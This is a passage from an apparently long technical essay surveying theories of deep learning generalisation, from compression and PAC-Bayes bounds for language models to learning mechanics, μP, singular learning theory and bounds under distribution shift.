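$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_f Q(f)\ln\frac{Q(f)}{\pi(f)}.$$

The divergence is smaller if many versions of the network do equally well. Suppose a file of 8,000 bits describes 1,000 weights, and each weight could take any of 16 neighbouring values without changing the training error. Any of the 16 will do, so each weight needs four fewer bits and the total falls to 4,000. The last figure in the table then falls from 0.24 to about 0.17. Theorists call such a solution flat, because the loss hardly changes when the weights change slightly. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one rule, the divergence is again $\ln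 1/\pi(f)$, so PAC-Bayes bounds can cover ordinary networks too.

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also applies to the countable-hypothesis bound, because that bound's proof works equally well in the other direction, with $\ln 2/\delta$ in place of $\ln 1/\delta$. For most training sets, the bound's margin for their linear classifier must therefore be close to 1, whatever prior is fixed in advance. The classifier memorises noise, so it has no short description. The useful bounds are for networks that can be compressed, often because researchers trained them to be.

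Such bounds can be fairly tight for image networks. Wilson cites one that holds with at least 95% probability and limits the error of a compressed network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measured a test error of about 14% on the same task for their small Inception network.

### Soft inductive biases

Wilson argues more broadly that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. He says networks do well because they combine great flexibility with a soft inductive bias, a preference for some rules that does not exclude the others. The traditional advice was to exclude complicated rules altogether, for example by fitting a straight line instead of a high-degree polynomial.

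Wilson's simplest example keeps the high-degree polynomial, $f(x,w)=\sum_j w_jx^j$, and minimises

$$-\ln p(y\mid f(x,w))+\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad\gamma>1.$$

The first term measures how badly the curve fits the data, and the second penalises higher powers more heavily. With $\gamma=2$, a coefficient of $x^{10}$ adds 512 times as much to the penalty as an equal coefficient of $x$. If the data lie on a line, the line is the fit with the lowest total, and higher powers appear only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty, one without it and a quadratic on three problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every training set size.

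A 150th-degree version fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly. Theorists call this combination benign overfitting, and it occurs in other models too. Wilson fitted a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from the similarity between inputs, to CIFAR-10 with some of the labels altered. The model fitted every label, and its test accuracy declined steadily as more labels were altered, much as it did for the networks of Zhang and colleagues.

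Memorised noise is harmless if it hardly affects predictions on new inputs, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier. The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* describes the general condition for linear models. Most of the variation in inputs must lie in few directions compared with the number of examples, and the remaining variation must be diffuse enough that wrong labels do not obscure the signal. It is unclear how far this condition applies to deep networks, which learn their own features.

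Double descent is a similar puzzle. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak around the size where it can just fit the training set, and then falls again. Wilson traces the first reports to at least 1989.

In his linear example, every feature equals the answer $y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. When there are as many features as examples, only one setting of the weights fits the training set exactly. It usually needs large weights, which amplify the noise in new inputs. With far more features than examples, many settings fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. This comes close to averaging all the features. Averaging 100 features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.01, so adding features beyond the peak improves the predictions.

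Wilson follows the change through the effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. It roughly counts the directions in which the data determine the weights. With $\alpha=1$ and curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01, it is about 2. In both the linear model and an 18-layer ResNet, it rose up to the peak and fell afterwards. Past the peak, larger networks have similar training errors but compress better, so their bounds improve too.

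### Why a learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner cannot succeed without a bias toward some labellings over others. If there are two labels and every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, each unseen input has either label in half of the labellings, so every learner is wrong half the time on average. Learning works only if some labellings are more likely than others in real problems and the learner's bias suits those problems.

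*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured the bias of small networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. About $1.8\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. A learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

When Mingard and colleagues set the weights at random, the probability that an untrained network computed a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. But the number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the network's function was about as likely to be simple as complicated.

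Drawing the starting weights of one type of network from a wider distribution can weaken the bias. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complicated functions. After training to zero error, the networks did much worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated targets.

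### Whether a bound explains anything

Mingard's experiment addresses why training finds a compressible rule at all. The bounds leave this question open because they only certify a network that has already been trained. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects that a bound makes no falsifiable prediction. It is a theorem, so if its proof is correct, no experiment on networks can refute it.

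*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) argues that, to reach a given level of error, a PAC-Bayes bound needs a prior that already favours rules with low enough error, and that the bound does not explain why such a prior would suit the problem.

Wilson bases his answer partly on experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, which suggests that among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise far outnumber those that do not. He also acknowledges that researchers do not yet know why larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple rules.

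As the critics say, the bounds alone don't explain this bias, but Wilson is right that a model can fit noise and still predict well without contradicting long-established theory.

### Bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its cross-entropy loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous because it doesn't guarantee that a model does better than guessing.

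Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, counted whole documents as examples. The model's loss also has no upper limit, so they mixed its predictions with uniform guessing over tokens, giving the guessing a small weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token, and that loss cannot exceed 18.9 bits.

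They also had to compress the model heavily. They trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expanded into changes to the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). The best bound was 12.12 bits, and the compressed model's measured loss was 10.53 bits. A normally trained model had a loss of 4.35 bits but a bound of 70.76. The 12.12-bit bound applies only to the compressed model, which often writes ungrammatical text. A loss of 12.12 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 4,450 equally likely tokens, and 4.35 bits to guessing among about 20.

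Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then counted individual tokens as examples. They used Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but allows each example to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the models needed much less compression. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to 2 bits per weight, they obtained bounds of 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion weights and 6.39 with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

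These guarantees cover rounded versions of models that people use. The largest model has the worst bound because its size, 140 billion bits, adds about 0.20 times the range of the loss to the bound, compared with 0.06 times for the smallest model. The guarantees cover only the average loss when a new next token is drawn for each context in the training text. They do not cover new contexts.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by taking account of how much the loss varies. With natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat, their bound is

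$$R_{sq}\le\hat R+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R),\qquad C\approx\frac ND\,b\ln2.$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss of a rounded and smoothed version of the model, so the original model again has no guarantee. $\hat R$ is the original's training loss, and $V$ is the number of possible tokens. The bound has three main ingredients:

- $N/D$, the number of weights per training token, which determines the complexity $C$ together with $b$, the number of bits per weight
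- $\Sigma$, which measures how much the loss varies from token to token
- $\hat R_q-\hat R$, the increase in training loss caused by rounding

For a fixed amount of compute, training works best with about 20 tokens per weight, whatever the model's size, so $C$ need not grow with the model. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues take $C$ to be about 1/9, and $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss to be about 0.1 each. The terms after $\hat R$ are then about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which add up to about 1.8 nats. With a typical training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is about 3.8 nats. That is useful, since guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats, but the added terms are almost as large as the training loss.

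They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of openly documented models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed on it. The bound fell as model size increased, and so did the training loss, the variation and the rounding loss. The two largest terms after the training loss, $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, did not shrink.

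A second estimate of $C$ suggests that they could. It supposes that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each token in a code based on the current model, and both then train on that token. The receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the text using the trained model, gives an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights. The bounds based on it are looser at Pythia's sizes but improve faster as models grow. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation does not explain why the models contain so little information.

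*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active inside a model instead of its weights, with mixed results. Its bound for Google's Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, barely better than guessing, and becomes vacuous when the number of calibration samples falls from 200,000 to 32,000.

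### Bounds for fine-tuned models

Descriptions can be much shorter if the base model is fixed in advance and only a small addition depends on the data. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits. With 1,000 examples, the bound on test error is the training error plus 0.33, but with 100 examples the added term is more than 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses priors that favour some prompts over others.

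*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the same idea to a common way of teaching models to reason. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The model's answers are partly random, so the proof treats that randomness as a separate input, drawn independently of the model.

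The last column of the table follows from their formula at 95% confidence. It includes 2.2 points to allow for the error in estimating the student's accuracy from a sample of 4,096 training questions.

| Task | Training questions | Size of the addition in bits | Allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
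| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance.

The calculation can leave out the base model's size only if the base model is independent of the training questions. Many of these questions came from public datasets, and if Qwen3.5 had already trained on them, the proof would not strictly apply. A held-out test of 4,096 fresh questions would give a tighter guarantee, with a margin of about 2 points, and would also work for the teacher. The compression bound is more interesting as evidence that such a small addition to the base model can capture a skill that carries over to new questions.

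All these bounds assume that the distribution stays the same, and a short description does not protect against a shift. "Rank the scans by hospital" is a very short rule, and a compression bound would certify its AUC of 0.861 on new scans from the same two hospital systems, just as it would for a rule based on signs of pneumonia. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee fails in a new domain unless labelled examples from that domain are available. With those examples, the formula no longer includes the model's size and only Hoeffding's term remains, so the guarantee comes from an ordinary test on the new distribution.

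## Theories that predict training behaviour instead of bounding error

Theorists have to study training itself to explain why it finds compressible rules. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It is meant to predict what usually happens in training, without guarantees for the worst case, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

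Researchers can record every weight and gradient in a training run, and they know the update rule exactly. But according to Simon and colleagues, training is hard to predict because so many quantities interact. They therefore look for simplified networks they can solve, limits in which large networks become simpler, and regularities in broad measurements such as the average loss.

### Which patterns a network learns first

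One simplification is to remove the nonlinear functions from a two-layer network, so that it computes $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could represent the same function, but the two-layer network learns differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how its weights change throughout training.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the solution to study how a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as petals. The singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. The strongest pattern is what all four have in common, and the next strongest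 is the difference between animals and plants.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are small, each pattern develops almost independently of the others. Let $a$ be the strength of its connection into the middle layer and $b$ the strength of its connection out. The network has learned the pattern when $ab=s$. For a small learning rate, gradient descent gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab),$$

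where $t$ counts passes through the data and $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each connection grows in proportion to the other, so learning is slow while both are small. If they start equal, the product $u=ab$ follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height after about $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0}$ passes. In a one-layer network, the curve is $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$ if the weight starts near zero, so every pattern is half learned after the same number of passes. The table uses a learning rate of 0.01 and $u_0=0.001$.

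| Pattern | Strength | Passes until half learned, two layers | Passes until half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 149 | 69 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 215 | 69 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 345 | 69 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 345 | 69 |

Saxe and colleagues (2013) compared the formula with a simulated nonlinear network on a similar task and found similar curves, though they warned that the match probably depends on the task. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) extended the approach to test error, and its predictions matched simulations of linear networks. Such a model fits noise late in training if the noise creates only weak patterns, so stopping in time avoids fitting most of it.

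Another solvable case keeps the nonlinear functions but treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their starting values. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs. Two inputs are similar if the same changes to the weights affect the network's output for both. The error in each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own fixed rate. Simon and colleagues report accurate predictions of the average test error.

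In these solutions, the linear network learns patterns in order of their strength in the training data, whether or not they hold elsewhere. If a hospital's mark predicts the label more strongly than the signs of pneumonia do, the network learns the mark first. The network learns nothing about a fifth item that never appears in training, because the weights leading from that item receive no gradient. Canatar and colleagues extended the kernel predictions to a different test distribution in 2021, but the calculation requires knowing that distribution.

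### Scaling laws and the edge of stability

Some regularities appear in networks that nobody can solve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that the test loss of a language model follows a power law. When neither data nor computing time is the bottleneck, the loss in nats per token is roughly

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. The formula gives a loss of about 2.83 with 100 million weights and 2.38 with a billion, so ten times as many weights reduce the loss by 16%. Similar laws relate the loss to the amount of data and computation. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict a loss near zero and no model can predict text perfectly.

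Nobody can yet derive such exponents reliably from the data and the architecture. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues, argues that correctly predicting an exponent would be strong evidence for a theory, because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method.

Scaling laws offer some evidence about distribution shift. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell roughly in parallel with the loss on the training distribution. But the scaling formula does not predict the gap between the two losses, so the gap has to be measured for each new source. The parallel fall on ordinary English prose also may not hold for more unusual inputs.

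Theorists have explained more fully another regularity, in sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. When each gradient step uses the whole training set, sharpness typically rises and then stays near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the earlier one-weight example, the loss $(2w-6)^2$ has a curvature of 8, and each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $1-8\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.25, the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$ and every step overshoots by more than the last. In a deep network, the overshooting also moves the weights towards flatter regions, which stops the sharpness from rising further. Simon and colleagues say that predictions of the weights' path based on this idea closely match experiments, but how sharpness affects test error is still an open question.

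### Infinitely wide networks

A network's behaviour can become simpler as its layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, the features, meaning the hidden units' responses to inputs, can either stay fixed during training or change, depending on how the designer scales the output and the learning rate.

Suppose a network with $N$ hidden units and a single input fixed at 1 outputs the sum of the products $a_iw_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight into unit $i$ and $a_i$ is the weight out of it. All the weights start with random signs and a size of about 1. The loss changes with the output at rate $g$. The table shows the size of the changes after one gradient step.

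| The sum is divided by | Learning rate | Change in the output | Change in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt N$ | $\eta$ | $2\eta g$ | $\eta g/\sqrt N$ |
| $N$ | $\eta N$ | $2\eta g$ | $\eta g$ |

The output changes by the same amount in both networks, but with 10,000 hidden units, each weight in the first moves only a hundredth as far as in the second. As the width grows, the first network's features stop changing and its training becomes kernel regression, while the second network can keep learning new features.

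Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30 instead, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

The frozen limit is easier to analyse but usually describes real networks less well, and it tends to overestimate how many examples they need. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to this limit during fine-tuning, so it may still be useful there. Many theorists believe that practical networks approximate infinite ones and that finite size mainly saves computation while somewhat reducing performance, but nobody has proved this. Even if it is true, we cannot tell from the limit alone whether the features a network learns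 will be useful on a different distribution.

### Tuning a small network for a large one

The theory of wide networks has one widely recognised practical use, which is helping engineers choose settings such as the learning rate before training a large model. Trying many values on the large model takes too much compute. Engineers would like to tune a small model and reuse its settings, but the best learning rate usually changes with the network's width.

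A common set-up of the same simple network leaves the sum undivided and starts the output weights at about $1/\sqrt N$ in size. One gradient step then changes the output by roughly $\eta gN$. A learning rate $\eta$ that works with 100 hidden units therefore changes the output 100 times as much with 10,000, which could make training unstable.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parameterisation, or μP, removes this dependence on width. It sets the learning rate to $\eta_0N^c$ and specifies the exponent $c$ and the size of the starting weights for each layer, so that the features keep changing by a similar amount as the network gets wider. In the second row of the table above, $c$ is 1. The theory predicts that the best value of $\eta_0$ will be nearly the same for all sufficiently wide networks.

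Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers trained on Wikipedia text. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models became wider, but with μP it hardly changed. In an interview published as Imbue's *learning mechanics*, Simon said that the method was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how engineers think about scaling.

The proof applies to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. μP predicts good training settings but not accuracy under distribution shift.

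### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can compute the same function. In the network $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, every pair of weights whose product is 3 gives $3x$. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. With $n$ examples, such a learner in effect ranks regions of weight space by

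$$nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss in the region and lower totals are better. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity. In an ordinary statistical model it is half the number of weights, which would be 1 here. Because only the product matters, it is actually ½, and the penalty for 10,000 examples falls from 9.2 to 4.6. A large network can therefore be much simpler than its number of weights suggests.

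Most tests have used small models. Hoogland and colleagues, for example, tracked an estimate of $\lambda$ in a two-layer language model and used it to identify stages in training. Researchers disagree about how far the theory applies to ordinary training. In a discussion of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one defender said the theory shows that very large Bayesian models need not generalise badly, but not why networks trained by gradient descent generalise well. A critic doubted that $\lambda\ln n$ is the most important term when a network has far more weights than it needs.

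The loss in the formula is an average over the training distribution, so two networks with the same $L$ and $\lambda$ can produce different outputs on inputs that never occur in that distribution. The theory gives no reason to prefer either network.

### Litman and Guo's theory

Elon Litman and Gabe Guo of Stanford, in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (May 2026), try to explain why noise in the training labels often does little harm. They track how a network's errors on the training examples change as it trains. Training reduces some combinations of these errors and leaves others untouched. They call the untouched combinations the reservoir and prove that these have no effect on any test output, because they never influenced the weights.

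The reservoir contains only errors that remain after training, so it cannot account for the networks of Zhang and colleagues, which fitted every wrong label. Litman and Guo use a second argument for noise that training does fit. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, while random fluctuations mostly cancel. After 10,000 one-unit steps, a consistent push adds up to 10,000 units and a random one to about 100. But a wrong label also pushes the weights the same way each time it appears in a batch. To limit this effect, Litman and Guo assume that replacing a couple of training examples hardly changes the relevant gradients.

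They turned this idea into a training rule. It updates a weight only if

$$\mu^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its gradient over a batch of $b$ examples. With 32 examples and a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0.1 is too small and a mean of 0.2 is large enough.

Litman and Guo tested versions of the rule on three tasks:

- A network solving a physics equation from noisy starting data reached a target error in 2.4 times fewer steps than with the best-tuned standard optimiser.
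- A small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450.
- Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, learned from pairs of answers marked to show which was better, with 30% of the marks reversed. Its accuracy at identifying the preferred answer was 64.1%, compared with 56.6% under standard training.

These results suggest that the rule is useful, but it could work even if the wider theory is wrong. In a more direct test of the theory, Litman and Guo calculated the changes in a network's test outputs from the changes in its training outputs, with a relative error of 16.5%. The calculation uses gradients from the whole run, so it describes a completed run and cannot forecast a new one.

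The reservoir result shows that certain training errors do not affect the network's outputs on any test inputs, including OOD ones, but those outputs can still be wrong for other reasons. The training rule assumes that new examples come from the training distribution. If a hospital's mark helps to predict the label in every batch, its gradient is consistent and the rule lets the network learn it.

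### Does deep learning have a theory?

In a 2017 prize lecture, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy because engineers used methods without knowing why they worked. He thought this was acceptable for photo-sharing systems but not for health care. Simon and colleagues agree that training large models is still closer to alchemy than to science, but expect this to change. Wilson thinks long-established theory already explains much of what seems mysterious.

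In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), the AI safety writer LawrenceC disagreed with Simon and colleagues, arguing that learning mechanics mostly explains facts that experimenters already knew and has produced little of practical value. LawrenceC considered μP an exception, but thought engineers could have found similar rules by experiment or from a toy model. LawrenceC also considered the programme less ambitious than efforts to work out what algorithm a particular network has learned, and so too narrow to count as a theory of deep learning as a whole.

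LawrenceC partly withdrew the criticism three days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The review had treated μP as one brilliant researcher's isolated success. Further reading showed that μP built on several years of work on how signals pass through wide networks, and LawrenceC accepted that this research had made predictions that were confirmed in practice. LawrenceC still saw no established theory of why overparameterised networks generalise, why some architectures work better, or which features a network will learn.

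The second assessment seems fairer. μP predicted something that engineers could check and use, whereas the power law for loss is still mainly a curve fitted to data. Neither explains why a particular network gives a particular answer.

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments now require few resources, and that other sciences took decades to mature. They accept that a full theory of language models is far off but expect partial theories to be useful before then.

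Other critics say the field really needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues want that as well as a theory of training, and they note that networks with different architectures often learn similar things. For example, different image generators can produce almost the same picture from the same random noise. In an interview with Imbue, its co-founder Josh Albrecht cautioned that this similarity depends on overlap in the training data, since a model trained only on red images could not match one trained only on blue ones. *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports that there is no satisfactory theory of data yet.

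Another objection is that AI systems will understand deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved during a transition and argue that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. LawrenceC considered this their weakest answer, partly because it relies on present theory being useful.

### What a theory could do for AI safety

Simon and colleagues argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify which properties of a model matter, so rules would not have to rely on crude measures such as training compute. In the interview, Simon's co-author Daniel Kunin added that tracing a model's behaviour to particular training data would help with regulation and copyright disputes.

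They also hope to support mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activity, or that only a few components handle it. A theory of training might show when such assumptions hold. It would not by itself show what a given model has learned, and LawrenceC doubts that learning mechanics could ever be used to audit one.

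These benefits are still mostly hopes. Simon and colleagues list ten open questions for the field, and none concerns how accurate a network will be when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

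## What can be proved when the test distribution differs

The error bounds described so far apply only to new data from the training distribution. They extend most easily to covariate shift with overlapping supports, where each input keeps its correct answer and every test input could also have appeared in training, though perhaps very rarely.

### Reweighting the training data

Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities of the input $x$ in training and in testing, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the network is wrong on $x$. Under covariate shift $e(x)$ is the same in both, so

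$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,e(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[w(x)\,e(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Importance weighting estimates the test error from held-out examples of the training distribution by multiplying each mistake by $w(x)$. Engineers can also train a network on the weighted loss.

Suppose children are 0.1% of the patients in the training data and 10% of those at a new clinic. A child's scan then has a weight of 100, and an adult's has a weight of about 0.9. If a model has a training error of 0.1% and all its errors are on children, it is wrong about every child, so its error at the clinic is at least 10%.

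The weights correct the average but do not make up for the shortage of data. Among 10,000 held-out scans, only about 10 are of children, and those 10 determine the estimate for a tenth of the clinic's patients. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted loss, which rises from 1 to 100. With 10,000 examples, the margin therefore grows from 1.4 percentage points to 136, which is vacuous. Weighting also does little for an overparameterised network that has fitted every training example, because its weighted training error is zero whatever weights the examples are given.

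Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express the cost through a weight ratio,

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

Here $E$ is any set of inputs with a test probability of at least $\varepsilon$, and the ratio measures how much rarer such a set can be in training. In the clinic example, $\rho(0.1)$ is 0.01. A rule that is wrong on at least $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs must be wrong on at least $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$ of the training inputs, so guaranteeing a test error below 10% means getting the error under the training distribution below 0.1%. If some rule in the class is exactly right, this guarantee takes somewhat more than $1/\rho$, or 100, times as many examples as it would without a shift. If at least $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs could never occur in training, $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is zero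 and no number of examples is enough.

### A bound based on telling the distributions apart

Importance weighting compares the two distributions input by input, which takes far more data than most problems supply. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compared them only in ways that matter to a given class of rules $\mathcal H$. For problems with two labels, they proved that every rule $f$ in the class satisfies

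$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+D+\lambda,$$

$$D=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_P[h\ne h']-\Pr_Q[h\ne h']\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

The first term is the error under the training distribution. The divergence $D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in testing and how often they disagree in training. It lies between 0 and 1, and theorists call twice this number the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single rule in the class can achieve on the two distributions. The bound holds even without covariate shift, but if the right answers change a lot, no rule does well on both distributions and $\lambda$ is large.

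The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$.

1. If $f$ is wrong on a test input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So $R_Q(f)\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_Q[f\ne h^*]$.
2. By the definition of $D$, $\Pr_Q[f\ne h^*]\le\Pr_P[f\ne h^*]+D$.
3. The two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[f\ne h^*]\le R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$.

Combining these gives the bound. For example, if $f$ has a training error of 5%, $h^*$ has an error of 2% on each distribution and $D$ is 0.10, the test error is at most 5% + 10% + 2% + 2% = 19%.

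A held-out test estimates the first term. The second can be estimated from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, chosen from the rules that mark where two members of $\mathcal H$ disagree. If the best such classifier gets a fraction $a$ of the training inputs and a fraction $b$ of the test inputs wrong, then $D=1-a-b$. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice people use whichever one training produces, which can underestimate $D$.

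Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the test distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small when there is reason to think one rule would work well on both distributions. Their example is a spam filter trained on mail from one group of users and then used for a new user, who gets different mail but mostly agrees with the group on what spam is.

For deep networks the bound is usually vacuous. Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognising network was wrong on fewer than 0.1% of scans from NIH or Mount Sinai, so $D$ between the two is above 0.998 for any class that contains this network and a constant classifier. Estimating $D$ from samples adds another term, $4\sqrt{(2d\ln 2m+\ln(2/\delta))/m}$, for a class of VC dimension $d$ and $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With one unit of VC dimension per weight, this term is about 110 for the small Inception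 network and 50,000 inputs. A smaller class would reduce both $D$ and this term, but it might not contain any rule that works on both distributions, and then $\lambda$ would rise.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the approach to other loss functions with a related distance. Engineers have applied the idea by training networks whose internal features look the same under both distributions, so that $D$ is small for the layers that use them. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which matched features and a low training error do not lead to a low test error. Suppose half the scans in each hospital show pneumonia, and the network gives the feature +1 to sick patients in the first hospital and healthy patients in the second, and −1 to everyone else. The feature then has the same distribution in both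 hospitals, but a classifier that uses it to diagnose every patient correctly in the first hospital misdiagnoses every patient in the second.

### What no learner can do without test labels

The bound applies to a learner that ignores the test inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that in general no learner can use those inputs to avoid depending on $D$ and $\lambda$, even under covariate shift.

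In one of their examples, inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Training inputs come from the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and test inputs come from the even-numbered points. The rules in the class output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, so two rules disagree on an interval. With 1,000 points of each kind, any interval holds nearly the same share of both, so $D$ is at most 0.001. But the test labels could be all 0 or all 1, and either is consistent with covariate shift because no test input occurs in training.

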